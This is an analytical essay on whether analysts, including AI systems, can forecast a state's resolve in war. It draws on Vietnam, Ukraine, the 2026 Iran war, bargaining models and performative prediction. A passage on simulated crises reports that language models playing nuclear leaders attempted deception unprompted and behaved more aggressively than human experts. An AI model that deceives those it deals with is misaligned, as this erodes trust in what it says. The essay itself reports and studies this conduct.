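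Several officials made fairly specific forecasts in 1965. John McNaughton at the Defense Department gave the United States a fifty-fifty chance of success by 1968. At the end of the year, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara gave it the same chance by early 1967. The CIA thought Hanoi would probably change its strategy, at least for a time, if it came under damaging attack and saw no prospect of an early victory.

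The United States did inflict the punishment. Its official count of Communist battle deaths from 1965 to 1974 was 950,765, which was almost certainly too high. Defense Department analysts who examined captured documents thought the 1966 count was overstated by at least 30%. Mueller estimates 500,000 to 600,000 deaths, partly because the North Vietnamese general Vo Nguyen Giap agreed in a 1969 interview that he had already lost half a million men.

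Mueller divides the Communists' battle deaths by a population of 20 million, made up of the North and its supporters in the South, and concludes that they lost 2.5% to 3% of their people in battle. In a standard list of 100 international wars since 1816, very few participants had lost as much as 2%. Most of those that did were fighting for survival in the world wars. Japan surrendered in 1945 after losing 1.4%. In Korea, the Chinese and North Koreans accepted a settlement after losing less than 0.2% of their combined population.

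The result depends on using 20 million as the population. The Communists lost about 1.7% to 2% of the population of both parts of Vietnam, or 3.1% to 3.8% of the North's alone. Even the lowest of these figures is above Japan's, so Mueller's comparison holds up fairly well. Mueller concludes that American officials made a reasonable mistake, because they had reason from past wars to expect North Vietnam to give up, and it turned out to be an extreme exception.

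Most of this error was about resolve. The Americans could do roughly as much damage as they expected. Secretary of State Dean Rusk said in 1971 that he had underestimated North Vietnam's resistance and determination. But some military leaders also misjudged strength. They thought they could seriously deplete the North's supply of men of fighting age, which Defense Department analysts found physically impossible.

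It is less clear which component of resolve the officials misjudged. Mueller emphasises cost tolerance, because North Vietnam could have withdrawn to its own territory at any time and tried again later, an option Japan did not have in 1945. Richard Betts and Frederick Brown, in replies published with Mueller's article, think the officials misjudged the North's stake in the war. Betts writes that the North regarded the South as part of itself, so its interest in unification may have been close to absolute. Brown sees the war as part of a two-thousand-year struggle for independence and thinks American officials judged the North's losses by American standards.

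Mueller replies that the Vietnamese had also accepted foreign rule for long periods, and had never suffered losses anywhere near this large to resist it. They had accepted partition in 1954. All three agree that North Vietnam was willing to accept enormous losses for unification. Its behaviour does not show whether it valued unification unusually highly or minded the losses unusually little, and a low $c$ in the bargaining model is ambiguous in the same way.

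Leaders' public statements around 1965 gave outsiders little help in judging which side would hold out longer. North Vietnamese leaders said repeatedly that they would fight for ten or twenty years if necessary, and they meant it. Lyndon Johnson sounded much the same when he said that the United States would not grow tired, but it did. Mueller remarks that one hardly expects a leader to announce that the country will quit if it does not win in six months. The journalist Harrison Salisbury found better evidence when he visited the North in 1966. He at first took ordinary people's talk of a twenty-year war for propaganda, but came to think that they believed it.

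People who were looking for signs of weakness also found them. After the heavy bombing of Hanoi in late 1972, Admiral Sharp argued that the North's will had broken, partly because an American prisoner had seen frightened guards with "ashen" cheeks. Mueller is rightly sceptical, because the North had adapted to each earlier escalation and nobody knows what its limit was. It might have given up after losing 4% or 5% of its people, or it might have fought on until it was nearly exterminated.

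Betts also argues that the United States gave up first because it had much less at stake, although it was far stronger and suffered far less. In Betts's account, each side's tolerance for losses rose and fell with its hopes of success, and both sides changed their plans several times before the end. Ho Chi Minh had predicted that the Americans would kill ten of his people for every soldier they lost and would still tire first. He judged American resolve correctly, even though the war became a famous example of misjudged resolve.

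### Ukraine and Iran

Forecasts of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 were wrong about both material power and resolve. American intelligence agencies correctly warned that Russia would attack, but many officials expected Kyiv to fall within days. They overestimated the Russian army, which could not keep its columns north of Kyiv supplied and withdrew from the area after about five weeks. Some of them also underestimated Ukraine's resolve. Scott Berrier, who ran the Defense Intelligence Agency, told senators that March that he had wrongly questioned the Ukrainians' will to fight because he thought they were less ready than they should have been. Participants in Kertzer's experiments likewise treated military strength as evidence of resolve.

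Other American officials did better on resolve than on strength. Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, said at the time that the agencies had expected Putin to underestimate Ukrainian resistance, but had been less successful at predicting the problems he would have with his own army. Underestimating Ukrainian resolve and overestimating the Russian army would each lead an analyst to expect a quick Russian victory, so it is hard to say which error did more damage to the forecasts. The two were also connected, since Ukrainians had more reason to keep fighting once they saw that the Russian attack was failing.

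The retreat from Kyiv was poor evidence about Russia's resolve. It showed that the army was weaker than most people had thought, but Russia fought on for years and accepted hundreds of thousands of casualties.

Mueller could check the forecasts of 1965 because the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history leaked in 1971, contained dated predictions with odds attached. Fairly judging forecasts about the war with Iran that began in February 2026 requires similar records, with separate predictions of how well Iran's forces would perform and how much loss its government would accept.

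Analysts could not have determined from Iran's earlier history how much loss it would accept. In its war with Iraq in the 1980s, Iran had recovered nearly all its lost territory by 1982, but it fought on for six more years in the hope of bringing down Saddam Hussein. In 1988 it accepted a ceasefire that left him in power, which Ayatollah Khomeini compared to drinking poison. An analyst could cite the six years as evidence that Iran will bear almost anything, or the ceasefire as evidence that it has a limit. The stakes in that war were also different from those in 2026, so neither conclusion would easily apply.

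### Why famous mistakes do not give an error rate

These cases are famous largely because the forecasts were wrong, so they cannot show how often outsiders misjudge resolve. A broader count of wars helps a little. Lindley and Schildkraut found that states that started wars won more than 70% of the time before 1900 but only about a third of the time since 1945. They infer that miscalculation has become much more common. That is plausible, but Slantchev showed that a government may rationally start a war it does not expect to win. A defeat also does not show whether the loser misjudged its enemy's strength or its enemy's resolve.

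Counting only wars also exaggerates the error rate, because governments that judge each other correctly are more likely to settle. A government might, for example, judge its rival's resolve correctly in 90 of 100 disputes and underestimate it in the other 10. If 3 of the first group and 6 of the second end in war, a historian who studies only the 9 wars will find a misjudgement in two-thirds of them, although the government was wrong in only a tenth of the disputes.

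The opposite mistake is even harder to find. A government that overestimates its rival's resolve will offer more than it needs to, and the rival will usually accept. That leaves no war for historians to study, and the rival has good reason not to reveal that it would have settled for less.

Measuring a real error rate would require forecasts recorded in advance for many disputes, including those that ended quietly. Carter and Smith come closest, since their data include all the years in which leaders started no conflict. But their scores were tested on who starts a conflict, and there is no comparable record of forecasts about how much loss a country would accept before giving up.

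## What an AI analyst could infer from public data

An AI system could read far more of what a country publishes than any team of human analysts, including every budget, local newspaper and opinion poll. How well it could estimate resolve depends on how much these sources reveal about it and whether past crises provide enough evidence to learn from. Material power is easier to estimate in both respects.

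### What each unknown leaves behind

Satellites can photograph ships, airfields and ammunition depots, and an army can advance only as far as its trucks can supply it. With enough facts like these, an analyst can simulate a battle thousands of times and count how often each side wins to estimate $p$ directly. The estimate may still be bad, as it was for Russia's army in 2022, because photographs don't show skill or plans. But analysts can at least check parts of a simulation against weapons tests, exercises and other countries' wars.

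Resolve cannot be photographed, so an analyst has to infer it from speeches, past conduct, spending and polls. Speeches were little help in Vietnam, and past conduct usually involved different stakes. Spending tends to show how much a government values what is at stake rather than how many deaths it would accept, and poll respondents are answering about losses they have not yet suffered.

The way a government bargains is better evidence, but it reflects both strength and resolve. Suppose an analyst thinks A would win a war with probability 0.6 and sees B refuse a settlement that would give it 0.35. War is worth $0.4 - c_B$ to B, so if B isn't bluffing, its cost must be below 0.05. If A's chance of winning is really 0.5, war is worth $0.5 - c_B$ to B, and its cost need only be below 0.15. Overestimating A's chance of winning by 0.1 has made the analyst's upper limit on B's cost a third of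 what it should be.

Even if an analyst saw a thousand offers and learned exactly what war is worth to B, they would not learn how much of that value comes from a good chance of winning and how much from a low cost of fighting. An analyst who relies on bargaining alone therefore cannot know a rival's cost more precisely than its strength.

### An early success with power

Scholars have long measured relative military power with the capability ratio, which combines figures such as population, steel production, troops and military spending. In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, Carroll and Kenkel (2019) found that this ratio predicted how militarised disputes end barely better than random guessing. They then used machine learning to build a new score from the same data, and it predicted outcomes about ten times better.

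A tenfold improvement over a ratio that predicted almost nothing may still be modest. If the old ratio closed 2% of the gap between guessing and perfect prediction, for example, the new score would close 20%. But the gain came entirely from using the same data better, so the public figures contained information about power that scholars had failed to extract for decades.

When Carroll and Kenkel used the new score to repeat a 2008 study by William Reed and colleagues, they found, contrary to the original, that conflict was always most likely when the state with the fewest benefits held most of the power. The score also improved the fit of most of the 18 other analyses. A bad measure of strength can evidently distort findings about other causes of war, and it would probably distort estimates of resolve too.

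The score reflects more than $p$, because many disputes end when one side backs down, and a strong state may back down because it does not care enough. Some of the score's remaining errors are therefore probably due to resolve, but luck, skill and plans also contribute, so the errors cannot be used as a measure of resolve.

### Too few great wars

There have been only about a hundred interstate wars since 1816, and very deadly ones are rare. Suppose an analyst finds ten past wars that resemble the one it is studying, and in five of them the government gave up before losing 1% of its population. The best estimate of the chance that the government in the new war will do the same is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 81%. Even a superhuman analyst would need more information about each war to narrow that range, such as the minutes of the meetings in which governments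 decided to fight on.

Wars also differ enormously in size. In an article from Ohio State University's Mershon Center, the political scientist Bear Braumoeller explains that war deaths follow a power law, a pattern in which a few cases are vastly larger than the rest. One group of scholars looked at 24 phenomena that grow in proportion to how big they already are, and only earthquakes had a stronger tendency to snowball than wars did. Braumoeller concludes that the only difference between a small war and a very large one is chance. I would be too quick to rule out resolve on this evidence, since

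 many different processes can produce a power law, and differences in resolve could be part of one. But the pattern does mean that average losses in past wars are a poor guide to how much the next one will demand of a country.

Strikes, sieges and trade disputes are much more common than great wars, and an AI system could learn from them how people behave when they are trying to outlast each other. It is unclear how much of this would apply to a government that is losing thousands of soldiers a month.

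### The crises that happen

Crises are also not a random sample of disputes, because governments usually avoid starting disputes with rivals they expect to fight. Historians therefore mostly see crises in which a government did not expect its rival to fight.

Suppose A could demand land from 200 rivals. The land matters greatly to 100 of them, and 75 of these would fight for it. It matters little to the other 100, and 25 of these would fight. A also has a secret source in each country who reports whether the rival would fight and is right 80% of the time. A demands land from a rival if it thinks the chance of a fight is below 60%.

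A always makes the demand if the land matters little to the rival, because the chance of a fight is only 57% even when the source predicts one. If the land matters a lot, A makes the demand only when the source says the rival would give way. A makes 35 such demands, and the rival fights over 15 of them. An analyst who studied only the resulting crises would find that rivals fight 43% of the time for land they care about, although 75% of all such rivals would fight.

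More data of the same kind would only make the analyst more confident in the 43% figure. That figure is right for a crisis that has already begun, but badly wrong for a government that has no secret source and is deciding whether to start a crisis.

Rao (2026), in *Revenge of the Experts*, sees an advantage in using data only on crises, because the paper is about crises that have already begun. Most pairs of countries have no dispute, so the rate at which they go to war is a poor guide to a case in which troops are already moving. In the International Crisis Behavior project, a standard catalogue, about a quarter of international crises since 1945 involved no violence and 17% reached full-scale war. Crises that leaders saw as a threat to their country's existence led to serious clashes or war about 69% of the time, compared with 37% for less grave ones.

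Rao recommends judging resolve by what governments do, especially by acts that are harder to fake than an announcement. This is sensible, but such acts are hard to interpret. In the same data, about 19% of crises that began with a mobilisation or a show of force escalated, compared with 23% of those that began with verbal, political or economic acts. Mobilising may be a poor sign of resolve, or it may reveal resolve so well that the other side often gives way.

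*War Is in the Error Term* concludes more generally that if uncertainty causes war, the outbreak of war is partly random. A's offers already account for what A can see of B's resolve, so the wars that happen come from the part A could not see. An analyst could therefore estimate resolve well from public clues and still predict wars poorly.

### Combining weak clues

An analyst can also learn about a particular government from what it is doing now, and a superhuman analyst might have its largest advantage here. Suppose 60% of resolved governments and 50% of reluctant ones show a certain clue, such as a change to war widows' pensions. Finding the clue multiplies the odds of resolve by only 1.2. But twenty independent clues of this strength multiply the odds by $1.2^{20}$, or about 38. An analyst who began with even odds would then be 97% sure that the government is resolved.

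A human team would struggle to find twenty clues to a state's resolve, let alone work out how much weight each deserves. An AI system could look for them in hospital supply orders, officers' promotions and the differences between a leader's prepared speeches and unscripted answers. It could also avoid known human errors, such as treating military strength as a sign of resolve.

Leaders may reveal more than they intend because they also have to speak to their own side. A government that expects a long war needs to prepare millions of soldiers, officials and factory managers for it, and would have trouble telling them one thing and its rival another. Harrison Salisbury learned more about North Vietnam's resolve from ordinary people than from its leaders' statements.

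The calculation holds only if the clues are independent. If one propaganda ministry is the source of all twenty, they provide no more evidence than a single clue, and the analyst should be only 55% sure.

A government that knows its rivals are watching can also fake clues. Suppose resolved governments behave as before, but reluctant ones fake half of the clues they would otherwise not show. Then 75% of reluctant governments show any given clue, compared with 60% of resolved ones. If all twenty clues appear, an analyst using the old figures will still be 97% sure that the government is resolved, when the correct figure is about 1%. Combining many clues, which improves accuracy when they are genuine, can therefore make an analyst confident in the wrong answer when some are faked.

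Some clues are harder to fake than others. A government can make a speech for free, and if it controls the press, it can fill it with articles written mainly for foreign machines to read. Buying thousands of hospital beds costs money, but a government may think that worthwhile to win a concession. A government also can't fake a clue if it doesn't know its rivals use it, so an analyst has reason to keep its methods secret. The absence of a clue can also mislead, as it misled American leaders about China in 1950.

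### How good AI forecasters are

AI systems have recently become about as good as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that an AI system first won a seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest covering many kinds of events, in September 2026. Two months earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute concluded that AI models had probably matched superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, on its benchmark ForecastBench.

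Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions. De Neufville, who now works with an AI forecasting company, says in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that they are close to human performance.

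Most questions in these contests are about whether something will happen by a certain date, such as whether a company will file to sell its shares. Questions about resolve are usually conditional, such as whether a country would accept a ceasefire if it lost 50,000 soldiers. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts who spoke to Alexander expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still worse at such questions than top superforecasters.

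The adviser might learn little about resolve even from a correct answer to the question. A country that has lost 50,000 soldiers is often losing the war, so it may accept a ceasefire because it expects defeat rather than because it cannot bear the losses. To isolate cost tolerance, a forecaster has to predict what the country would do if its losses were higher but its military prospects were the same.

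Alexander describes one way to do this. The forecaster estimates the probability of every combination of the relevant conditions, then compares combinations that differ in only one condition. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human team to estimate but manageable for an AI system. At least one company already tries something similar, though no study has shown how well it works. The Forecasting Research Institute is studying the problem using the strategy game Freeciv, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

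### Five models and the war with Iran

The most relevant test so far comes from the war with Iran. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March 2026, from the eve of the first strikes to Iran's apology to its neighbours. For each moment, they gave five language models news articles published before it and asked for the probability of various developments. The war began after the models' training had ended, so their training data could not include what happened.

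Li and colleagues scored the five models on 42 questions with checkable answers. Each score measured how close the model's probability was to the outcome, so a perfect forecaster would get 1 and one that always said 50% would get 0.5. The models averaged 0.72.

| Subject of the questions | Number of questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Outbreak of the war | 13 | 0.74 |
| Spread of the war to new countries and targets | 13 | 0.67 |
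| Economic effects | 9 | 0.79 |
| Political signals and leadership | 7 | 0.67 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the models were more reliable at tracing economic and logistical effects than at interpreting ambiguous intentions. This is fairly weak evidence that resolve is harder to estimate than material facts, because there were only nine economic questions and some were easy, such as whether attacks on oil tankers could make oil prices volatile. The political score also combines very different results, since the models averaged 0.76 on questions about Iran's new supreme leader but only 0.61 on questions about what would follow the apology.

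The scoring method also rewards overconfidence. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 70% scores 0.58 on average, while one who says 100% scores 0.70. Li and colleagues acknowledge that confident answers can inflate a model's score, and they rely more on the models' written reasoning than on the numbers.

The models' reasoning shows how public diplomacy can mislead them. On 27 February, all five models identified American strikes on Iran as possibly imminent. But when Li and colleagues asked separately whether the United States might put sanctions or diplomacy first, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave a lot of weight to reports of progress in talks in Geneva. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated diplomacy much less likely, citing the momentum of the military build-up. The strikes began the next day. Whether or not anyone meant the talks as cover, a government hiding its intentions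 could have misled two of these models with hopeful news.

The models were better at discounting threats. After the first strikes, Iranian officials promised retaliation without limits, but the models generally predicted that Iran would aim at military targets. Gemini was less careful about Britain, giving a high chance of British involvement partly because opposition politicians were demanding it. Claude and GPT-5.4 gave more weight to the lack of British warships in the Gulf.

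None of the 42 questions was about how much loss either side would accept. The closest was an unscored question about how and when the war would end. By 6 March, the models tended to predict an informal pause within four to eight weeks, because the United States was running short of interceptors and the economic damage was growing. This is mainly a forecast of how fast losses would mount. It depends on there being a limit to the losses the governments would accept, but includes no estimate of that limit.

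The models also had little of the material that a serious study of resolve would use. The articles went back only to 1 February, and once there were too many to fit, Li and colleagues dropped the oldest. The models' information about Iran's earlier wars and long-term aims had to come mostly from their training. A newer model with a full archive might do considerably better.

### Models as opponents and as leaders

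Researchers can record each player's private intentions in a simulated crisis, but nobody can look up what a government would have done in a real one. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed its opponent and predicted the opponent's next action. It then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match.

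Payne found that the models reasoned in detail about what their opponents believed and would do, and that they attempted deception without being told to. But no model ever chose accommodation or withdrawal, even when it was losing badly, so a forecaster who always predicted that the opponent would not give in would have been right every time. The games can therefore test whether a model predicts its opponent's next step, but not whether it can tell an opponent who will eventually give in from one who never will.

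The models' behaviour also depended heavily on whether a game had a deadline. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its games against other models when there was no deadline, but only a third of those with one. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and 75% of those with one. An opponent who had seen GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would probably have thought it lacked resolve, and would have been surprised by its behaviour when time was running out. Human leaders may not change in the same way, and Payne warns that researchers need to check such simulations against what they know about human reasoning.

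The New York Times reported in January 2025 that the CIA had developed a chatbot that lets analysts question virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. This might help an analyst prepare for a meeting, but a good imitation of how a leader talks does not show how much loss the leader would accept. For example, a virtual Lyndon Johnson in 1965 would presumably have promised that the United States would not grow tired.

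Payne cites a 2024 study in which Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and could not represent meaningful differences between opponents. Today's models may well be better at this, but anyone using a language model to simulate a leader and judge that leader's resolve should first check that a simulated hawk and a simulated dove give up at different points.

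### What would show that a model can estimate resolve

A convincing test would have the model forecast how many losses a government will tolerate, rather than whether war will break out. For each dispute, the model could give the probability that the government would give up before it had lost 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 soldiers. If the government won after losing 20,000, researchers could score the first two forecasts but not the third, because the war ended before losses reached 100,000.

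The test would also have to separate resolve from strength. Researchers could compare the model with a simpler one given only the two sides' military capabilities and how often similar crises had escalated. If the first model predicted who would give way no better than the simpler one, there would be no evidence that it could infer resolve. Disputes in which the stronger side cared less would be the most useful, because strength and resolve then predict different outcomes.

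Testing the models on real crises as they occur would be slow. Suppose the simpler model correctly predicts which side gives way 60% of the time and the better one 70%. Researchers would need about 180 crises for an 80% chance of showing that the difference was not luck. The International Crisis Behavior project lists roughly five crises a year, so this would take more than three decades. Past wars could supply more cases, but a model trained on accounts of those wars has already been exposed to their outcomes, and Li and colleagues cite evidence that instructing it to ignore them does not work reliably. Researchers could instead train a model only on text written before a particular war, but that model would be weaker.

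Games with human players would be much faster. Experimenters could secretly assign each player a chance of winning and a cost of fighting, with real money at stake, and show the model only the players' messages and moves. The model would estimate a player's chance of winning in half the games and a player's cost of fighting in the other half. The experimenters would know both numbers, so they could measure directly how much harder one was to estimate than the other.

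They could then repeat the games, telling the players that a machine was watching and that they would be rewarded for misleading it. If the model's estimates of cost became no better than guesses, it must have been relying on clues that are easy to fake. Failure in these games would be a strong reason not to trust the model to judge a government whose losses are measured in lives, though success would not prove that it could.

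## Whether resolve is chosen and so cannot be forecast

How much loss a country will accept may not be settled in advance, because governments at war decide repeatedly whether to go on, and a leader may not think seriously about giving up until the losses have happened. An analyst who counts a country's tanks is measuring something that already exists, while one who forecasts in January that the country will give up after 100,000 deaths is predicting a decision that its leader may not make until October. If nothing before October settles that decision, there is no fact for the analyst to discover, and greater skill would not improve the forecast.

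The claim that resolve is chosen, and so cannot be forecast, can be true only of the leader's part in it. South Vietnam's president could not have chosen to hold out in late April 1975, because most of the army had already collapsed. But where an army will still obey, the decision can come down to one person. In August 1945, after two atomic bombs and a Soviet attack, the six members of Japan's Supreme War Council split evenly over what terms to demand for surrender, and the emperor had to decide.

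People who say that resolve is chosen may mean that leaders have not decided yet, do not know what they will want later, may deliberately leave the decision to chance, or would change their minds if they heard the forecast. An analyst could handle some of these problems much better than others.

### Decisions nobody has made yet

A choice can be easy to predict before anyone has made it. Suppose B's leader will have to decide in six months whether to go on fighting, and has not thought about it yet. An analyst is sure that the leader will go on if the front holds, and also if the front breaks but a rich ally is still paying for the war. If the front has a 70% chance of holding, and the ally has a 60% chance of paying whether or not it holds, the chance that B fights on is

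$$0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.88$$

All of the uncertainty here is about the front and the ally. The leader's decision adds none, even though it is six months away.

Leaders usually have reasons for what they do, so someone who knows a leader's reasons, and how much weight the leader gives them, can often predict the choice. The neuroscientist Donald MacKay pointed out in *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?* that a choice unconnected to the chooser's earlier thinking would be irrational and hardly any freer as a result.

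Elections show that people's choices can be predictable even when they are free to choose either way. *The Simple Act of Voting* used surveys from five American presidential elections to test a model of how people decide. The model predicted both individual votes and the overall result well, and its errors were mostly the kind one would expect if people decided as it described. Voting is a much easier case than war, though, because millions of people make the same familiar choice every few years.

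The claim is more convincing when the reasons on each side are nearly balanced. In July 1945 an analyst could reasonably have predicted that Japan would surrender by the end of 1946, but predicting the week would have required predicting how six men would divide and which side the emperor would take. In such cases, honest analysts may have to keep their forecast close to 50% until shortly before the decision, no matter how much data they have.

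Material power also depends on choices that nobody has made yet, since a general may change the plan the night before an attack. If undecided choices made forecasting impossible, nobody could estimate $p$ either. Material power depends on such choices less than resolve does, because the general has the same army whatever the plan.

### What leaders know about themselves

In most bargaining models, a government knows its own resolve perfectly from the start. *Knowing One's Future Preferences* (Bas, Signorino and Whang 2013) drops this assumption. In its Correlated Agent Model, A decides whether to challenge B, B decides whether to resist, and if B resists, A either fights or backs down. The model treats A as two decision-makers, one who issues the challenge and one who makes the final choice. The second may be a different leader or the same leader some months later.

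Each side has private feelings about fighting and backing down, and a parameter, $\rho$, measures how strongly its earlier feelings correlate with its later ones. If $\rho$ is 1, A knows from the start exactly what it will want at the end, as in the usual models. If $\rho$ is 0, A's present feelings don't help it predict its later ones.

Suppose the public facts favour neither fighting nor backing down, but the leader who issues the challenge privately leans towards fighting by $z$ standard deviations. The formula in the model then simplifies to

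$$\Pr(\text{A will want to fight}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\rho z}{\sqrt{1 - \rho^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. With $z = 1$ and $\rho = 0.26$, the chance that A will still want to fight is only 61%. With $\rho = 0.99$ it is almost 100%.

Bas and colleagues estimated these values of $\rho$ for a challenger of average population and for the most populous challenger, using 93 crises between 1919 and 1931. Allowing $\rho$ to differ from 1 made the model fit significantly better and raised the share of decisions to fight that it predicted correctly from 59% to between 76% and 79%.

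The estimates are uncertain. A's final choice is visible in only 49 of the crises, of which it fought in 37 and backed down in 12. The link between population and self-knowledge has a p-value of 0.054, and when the model used a single $\rho$ for every country, the estimate was not significantly different from zero. Bas and colleagues suggest that random changes of opinion move the median position less in a large population, which seems a weak explanation for countries where a few people decided. They also expected democracies to know their future preferences less well, because their leaders change regularly, but found no significant effect. The study is better evidence that self-knowledge varies than of how much any particular country had.

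If A's self-knowledge is poor (a low $\rho$), B may learn little from even a sincere challenge about what A will eventually do. In the estimates, B was about 11% less likely to resist the most populous challengers than the least populous ones, because B could learn more from the most populous challengers' challenges. This problem should affect tying hands less, because it penalises the later decision-maker for backing down regardless of what the earlier one felt.

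An outsider may still know more than the leader about what the leader will choose. An analyst who could read the mind of a leader with a $\rho$ of 0.26 would be only 61% sure of the final choice. But the leader's feelings may change because of a lost election, a bad harvest or the death of a trusted adviser, and an outsider might foresee some of these events better than the leader. Similarly, a doctor who has watched hundreds of people try to give up smoking may predict whether a patient will relapse better than the patient can.

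Leaders may also be unsure of something that is already a fact, such as how much a strait or a province would be worth to them. Sorokin and Winter (2026), in *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, studied what happens when both sides get better at judging the prize's value to them. In their model, two sides escalate a confrontation until one gives way or a disaster ends it. Both get nothing if there is a disaster. Otherwise, the side that gives way gets 1, and the other gets 1 plus the prize's value to it.

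Suppose the prize could be worth anything from 0 to 10 to each side, with every value equally likely. If neither side knows the prize's value, both act as if it were worth 5, and the chance of a peaceful end is $2/(2 + 5)$, or 0.286. If each side privately learns its own value but nothing about the other's, the chance rises to 0.533. On average, each side plans to run the same amount of risk before giving way in both cases. But a side that learns it has little to gain will give way early, and one concession is enough to end the confrontation.

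The result depends on the two sides starting out alike. In another example, one side knew what the prize was worth to it, while the other knew almost nothing about what the prize was worth to itself. The less informed side gave way so quickly that peace was nearly certain, and giving that side slightly better information made disaster more likely. Sorokin and Winter also assume that the prize's value to one side reveals nothing about its value to the other, which would not hold for an oilfield of unknown size.

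### Leaving the decision to chance

A leader may want to be unpredictable. Suppose A is considering seizing small islands from B one at a time. An island is worth 2 to A if B lets it go, but A loses 3 if B resists. B does not need to resist every time to make this unprofitable. If it resists 40% of the time, A gets

$$0.6 \times 2 - 0.4 \times 3 = 0$$

on average. B therefore avoids most of the fights, as long as A cannot tell in advance which islands B will defend. If A could tell, it would seize only the others and gain an average of 1.2 for every island it considered. In Meirowitz and Sartori's model of secret arming, B had a similar reason to buy weapons only half the time.

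If B's leader really does roll a die, an analyst can correctly estimate the probability that B will resist, but cannot predict with certainty whether it will resist over any one island. A forecast of 40% will be accurate over a hundred islands. For each island, the best guess is that B will not resist, which is right 60% of the time. The odds are still enough for A to work out that seizing islands is not worthwhile.

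Leaders probably don't often decide about war by rolling a die. Once A has taken an island, B's threat has failed, and B's leader will usually prefer either to fight for the island or to let it go. Only a leader who is nearly indifferent between the two would follow the die, unless officers or a machine were already set to carry out the result automatically. It seems even less likely that a leader would roll a die over whether to accept another fifty thousand deaths.

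John Harsanyi, whose principle about shared information Fearon used, showed that a player who never randomises can look to a rival exactly like one who does. The player may be reacting to small considerations that the rival cannot see, such as the weather over an island or which admiral is on duty, though a better analyst might find them. People who try to behave randomly without a die or a computer also tend to fall into patterns, so a leader who relied on instinct might be more predictable than they realised.

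### Forecasts that reach the leader

The most interesting version of the claim concerns leaders who learn what others expect them to do. MacKay imagined an observer who knew everything about a person's brain, could calculate anything, and wanted to predict whether the person would choose porridge or prunes for breakfast. Even this observer could not show the person the prediction and be sure it would come true, because reading it would change the brain on which the observer had based it. If the observer revised the prediction to allow for that change, they would then have to allow for the effect of reading the new prediction, and so on without end.

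MacKay (1960), in *Man as a Mechanism*, concluded that such a prediction may be valid for the observer but cannot be valid for the chooser, who would be wrong to believe it. He did not think this required any break in physical cause and effect. In the earlier essay, MacKay accepted that if the brain follows strict physical laws, the observer could predict the choice by keeping the prediction secret. The argument therefore applies to telling someone a forecast, not to making one. It is also not specific to human freedom, since a simple program that reads a prediction and does the opposite would also prove the observer wrong.

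Forecasts of resolve usually give odds rather than a definite answer, and this can bring the endless corrections to a stop. Suppose that B's chance of resisting is 0.8 if nobody publishes a forecast. A published forecast changes the chance because B's allies send less help when they read that B is likely to hold out anyway. If the forecast is $F$, the chance becomes

$$R(F) = 0.8 - 0.5F$$

If an analyst publishes a forecast of 0.8, the chance falls to 0.4, so the forecast is wrong. Publishing 0.4 would raise the chance to 0.6, and publishing 0.6 would lower it to 0.5. If the analyst keeps correcting the forecast, the next numbers are 0.55 and 0.525, and they converge on about 0.53, the solution of $F = 0.8 - 0.5F$. This is the only forecast that is still accurate once published.

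Two papers in 1954 proved that such a forecast exists much more generally. Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), considered forecasts of economic events such as prices, and Herbert Simon considered election polls. *Performative Prediction* (2023) describes a simple picture that Simon used. Draw a square with the forecast along the bottom and the result up the side, both running from 0 to 1. Mark the result of publishing 0 on the left edge and the result of publishing 1 on the right edge. Any unbroken line between these two marks has to meet the square's rising diagonal somewhere, and on the diagonal the forecast equals the result. A correct public forecast therefore exists if the result changes continuously with the forecast. (B itself will either resist or not, but the chance that it resists can change continuously.)

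A published forecast therefore need not defeat itself, but the right one may be hard to find. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that the analyst has to know how people react to a forecast, including how much they believe it. If B's allies are only half as responsive as the analyst thinks, publishing a forecast of a 53% chance of resistance leads to an actual chance of 67%, when the correct forecast would have been 64%. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) similarly finds that forecasters can fully correct for a reaction they know exactly, but that uncertainty about the reaction generally biases the forecast.

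There may also be no correct forecast. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, argued that most self-defeating public forecasts have at least one correct alternative. But Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a correct forecast may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecast uses only a very narrow class of data.

The simplest way for every published forecast to be wrong is for the reaction to jump suddenly at some threshold. Suppose that B's leader hates to look weak and will imprison anyone who talks of surrender if the published chance of surrender is above one half, and that B is certain to fight on if the leader does this and certain to surrender otherwise. If an analyst publishes 70%, B fights on, and if the analyst publishes 30%, B surrenders, so no published chance of surrender matches the actual one.

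Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) give an example with the same structure in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, where a forecast of many Covid cases leads governments to impose measures that prevent those cases. They propose forecasting what will happen given each possible response. For B, the analyst would say that surrender is certain if the leader does nothing and impossible if the leader cracks down. Both statements remain true after the leader reads them, because the forecast affects only which response the leader chooses.

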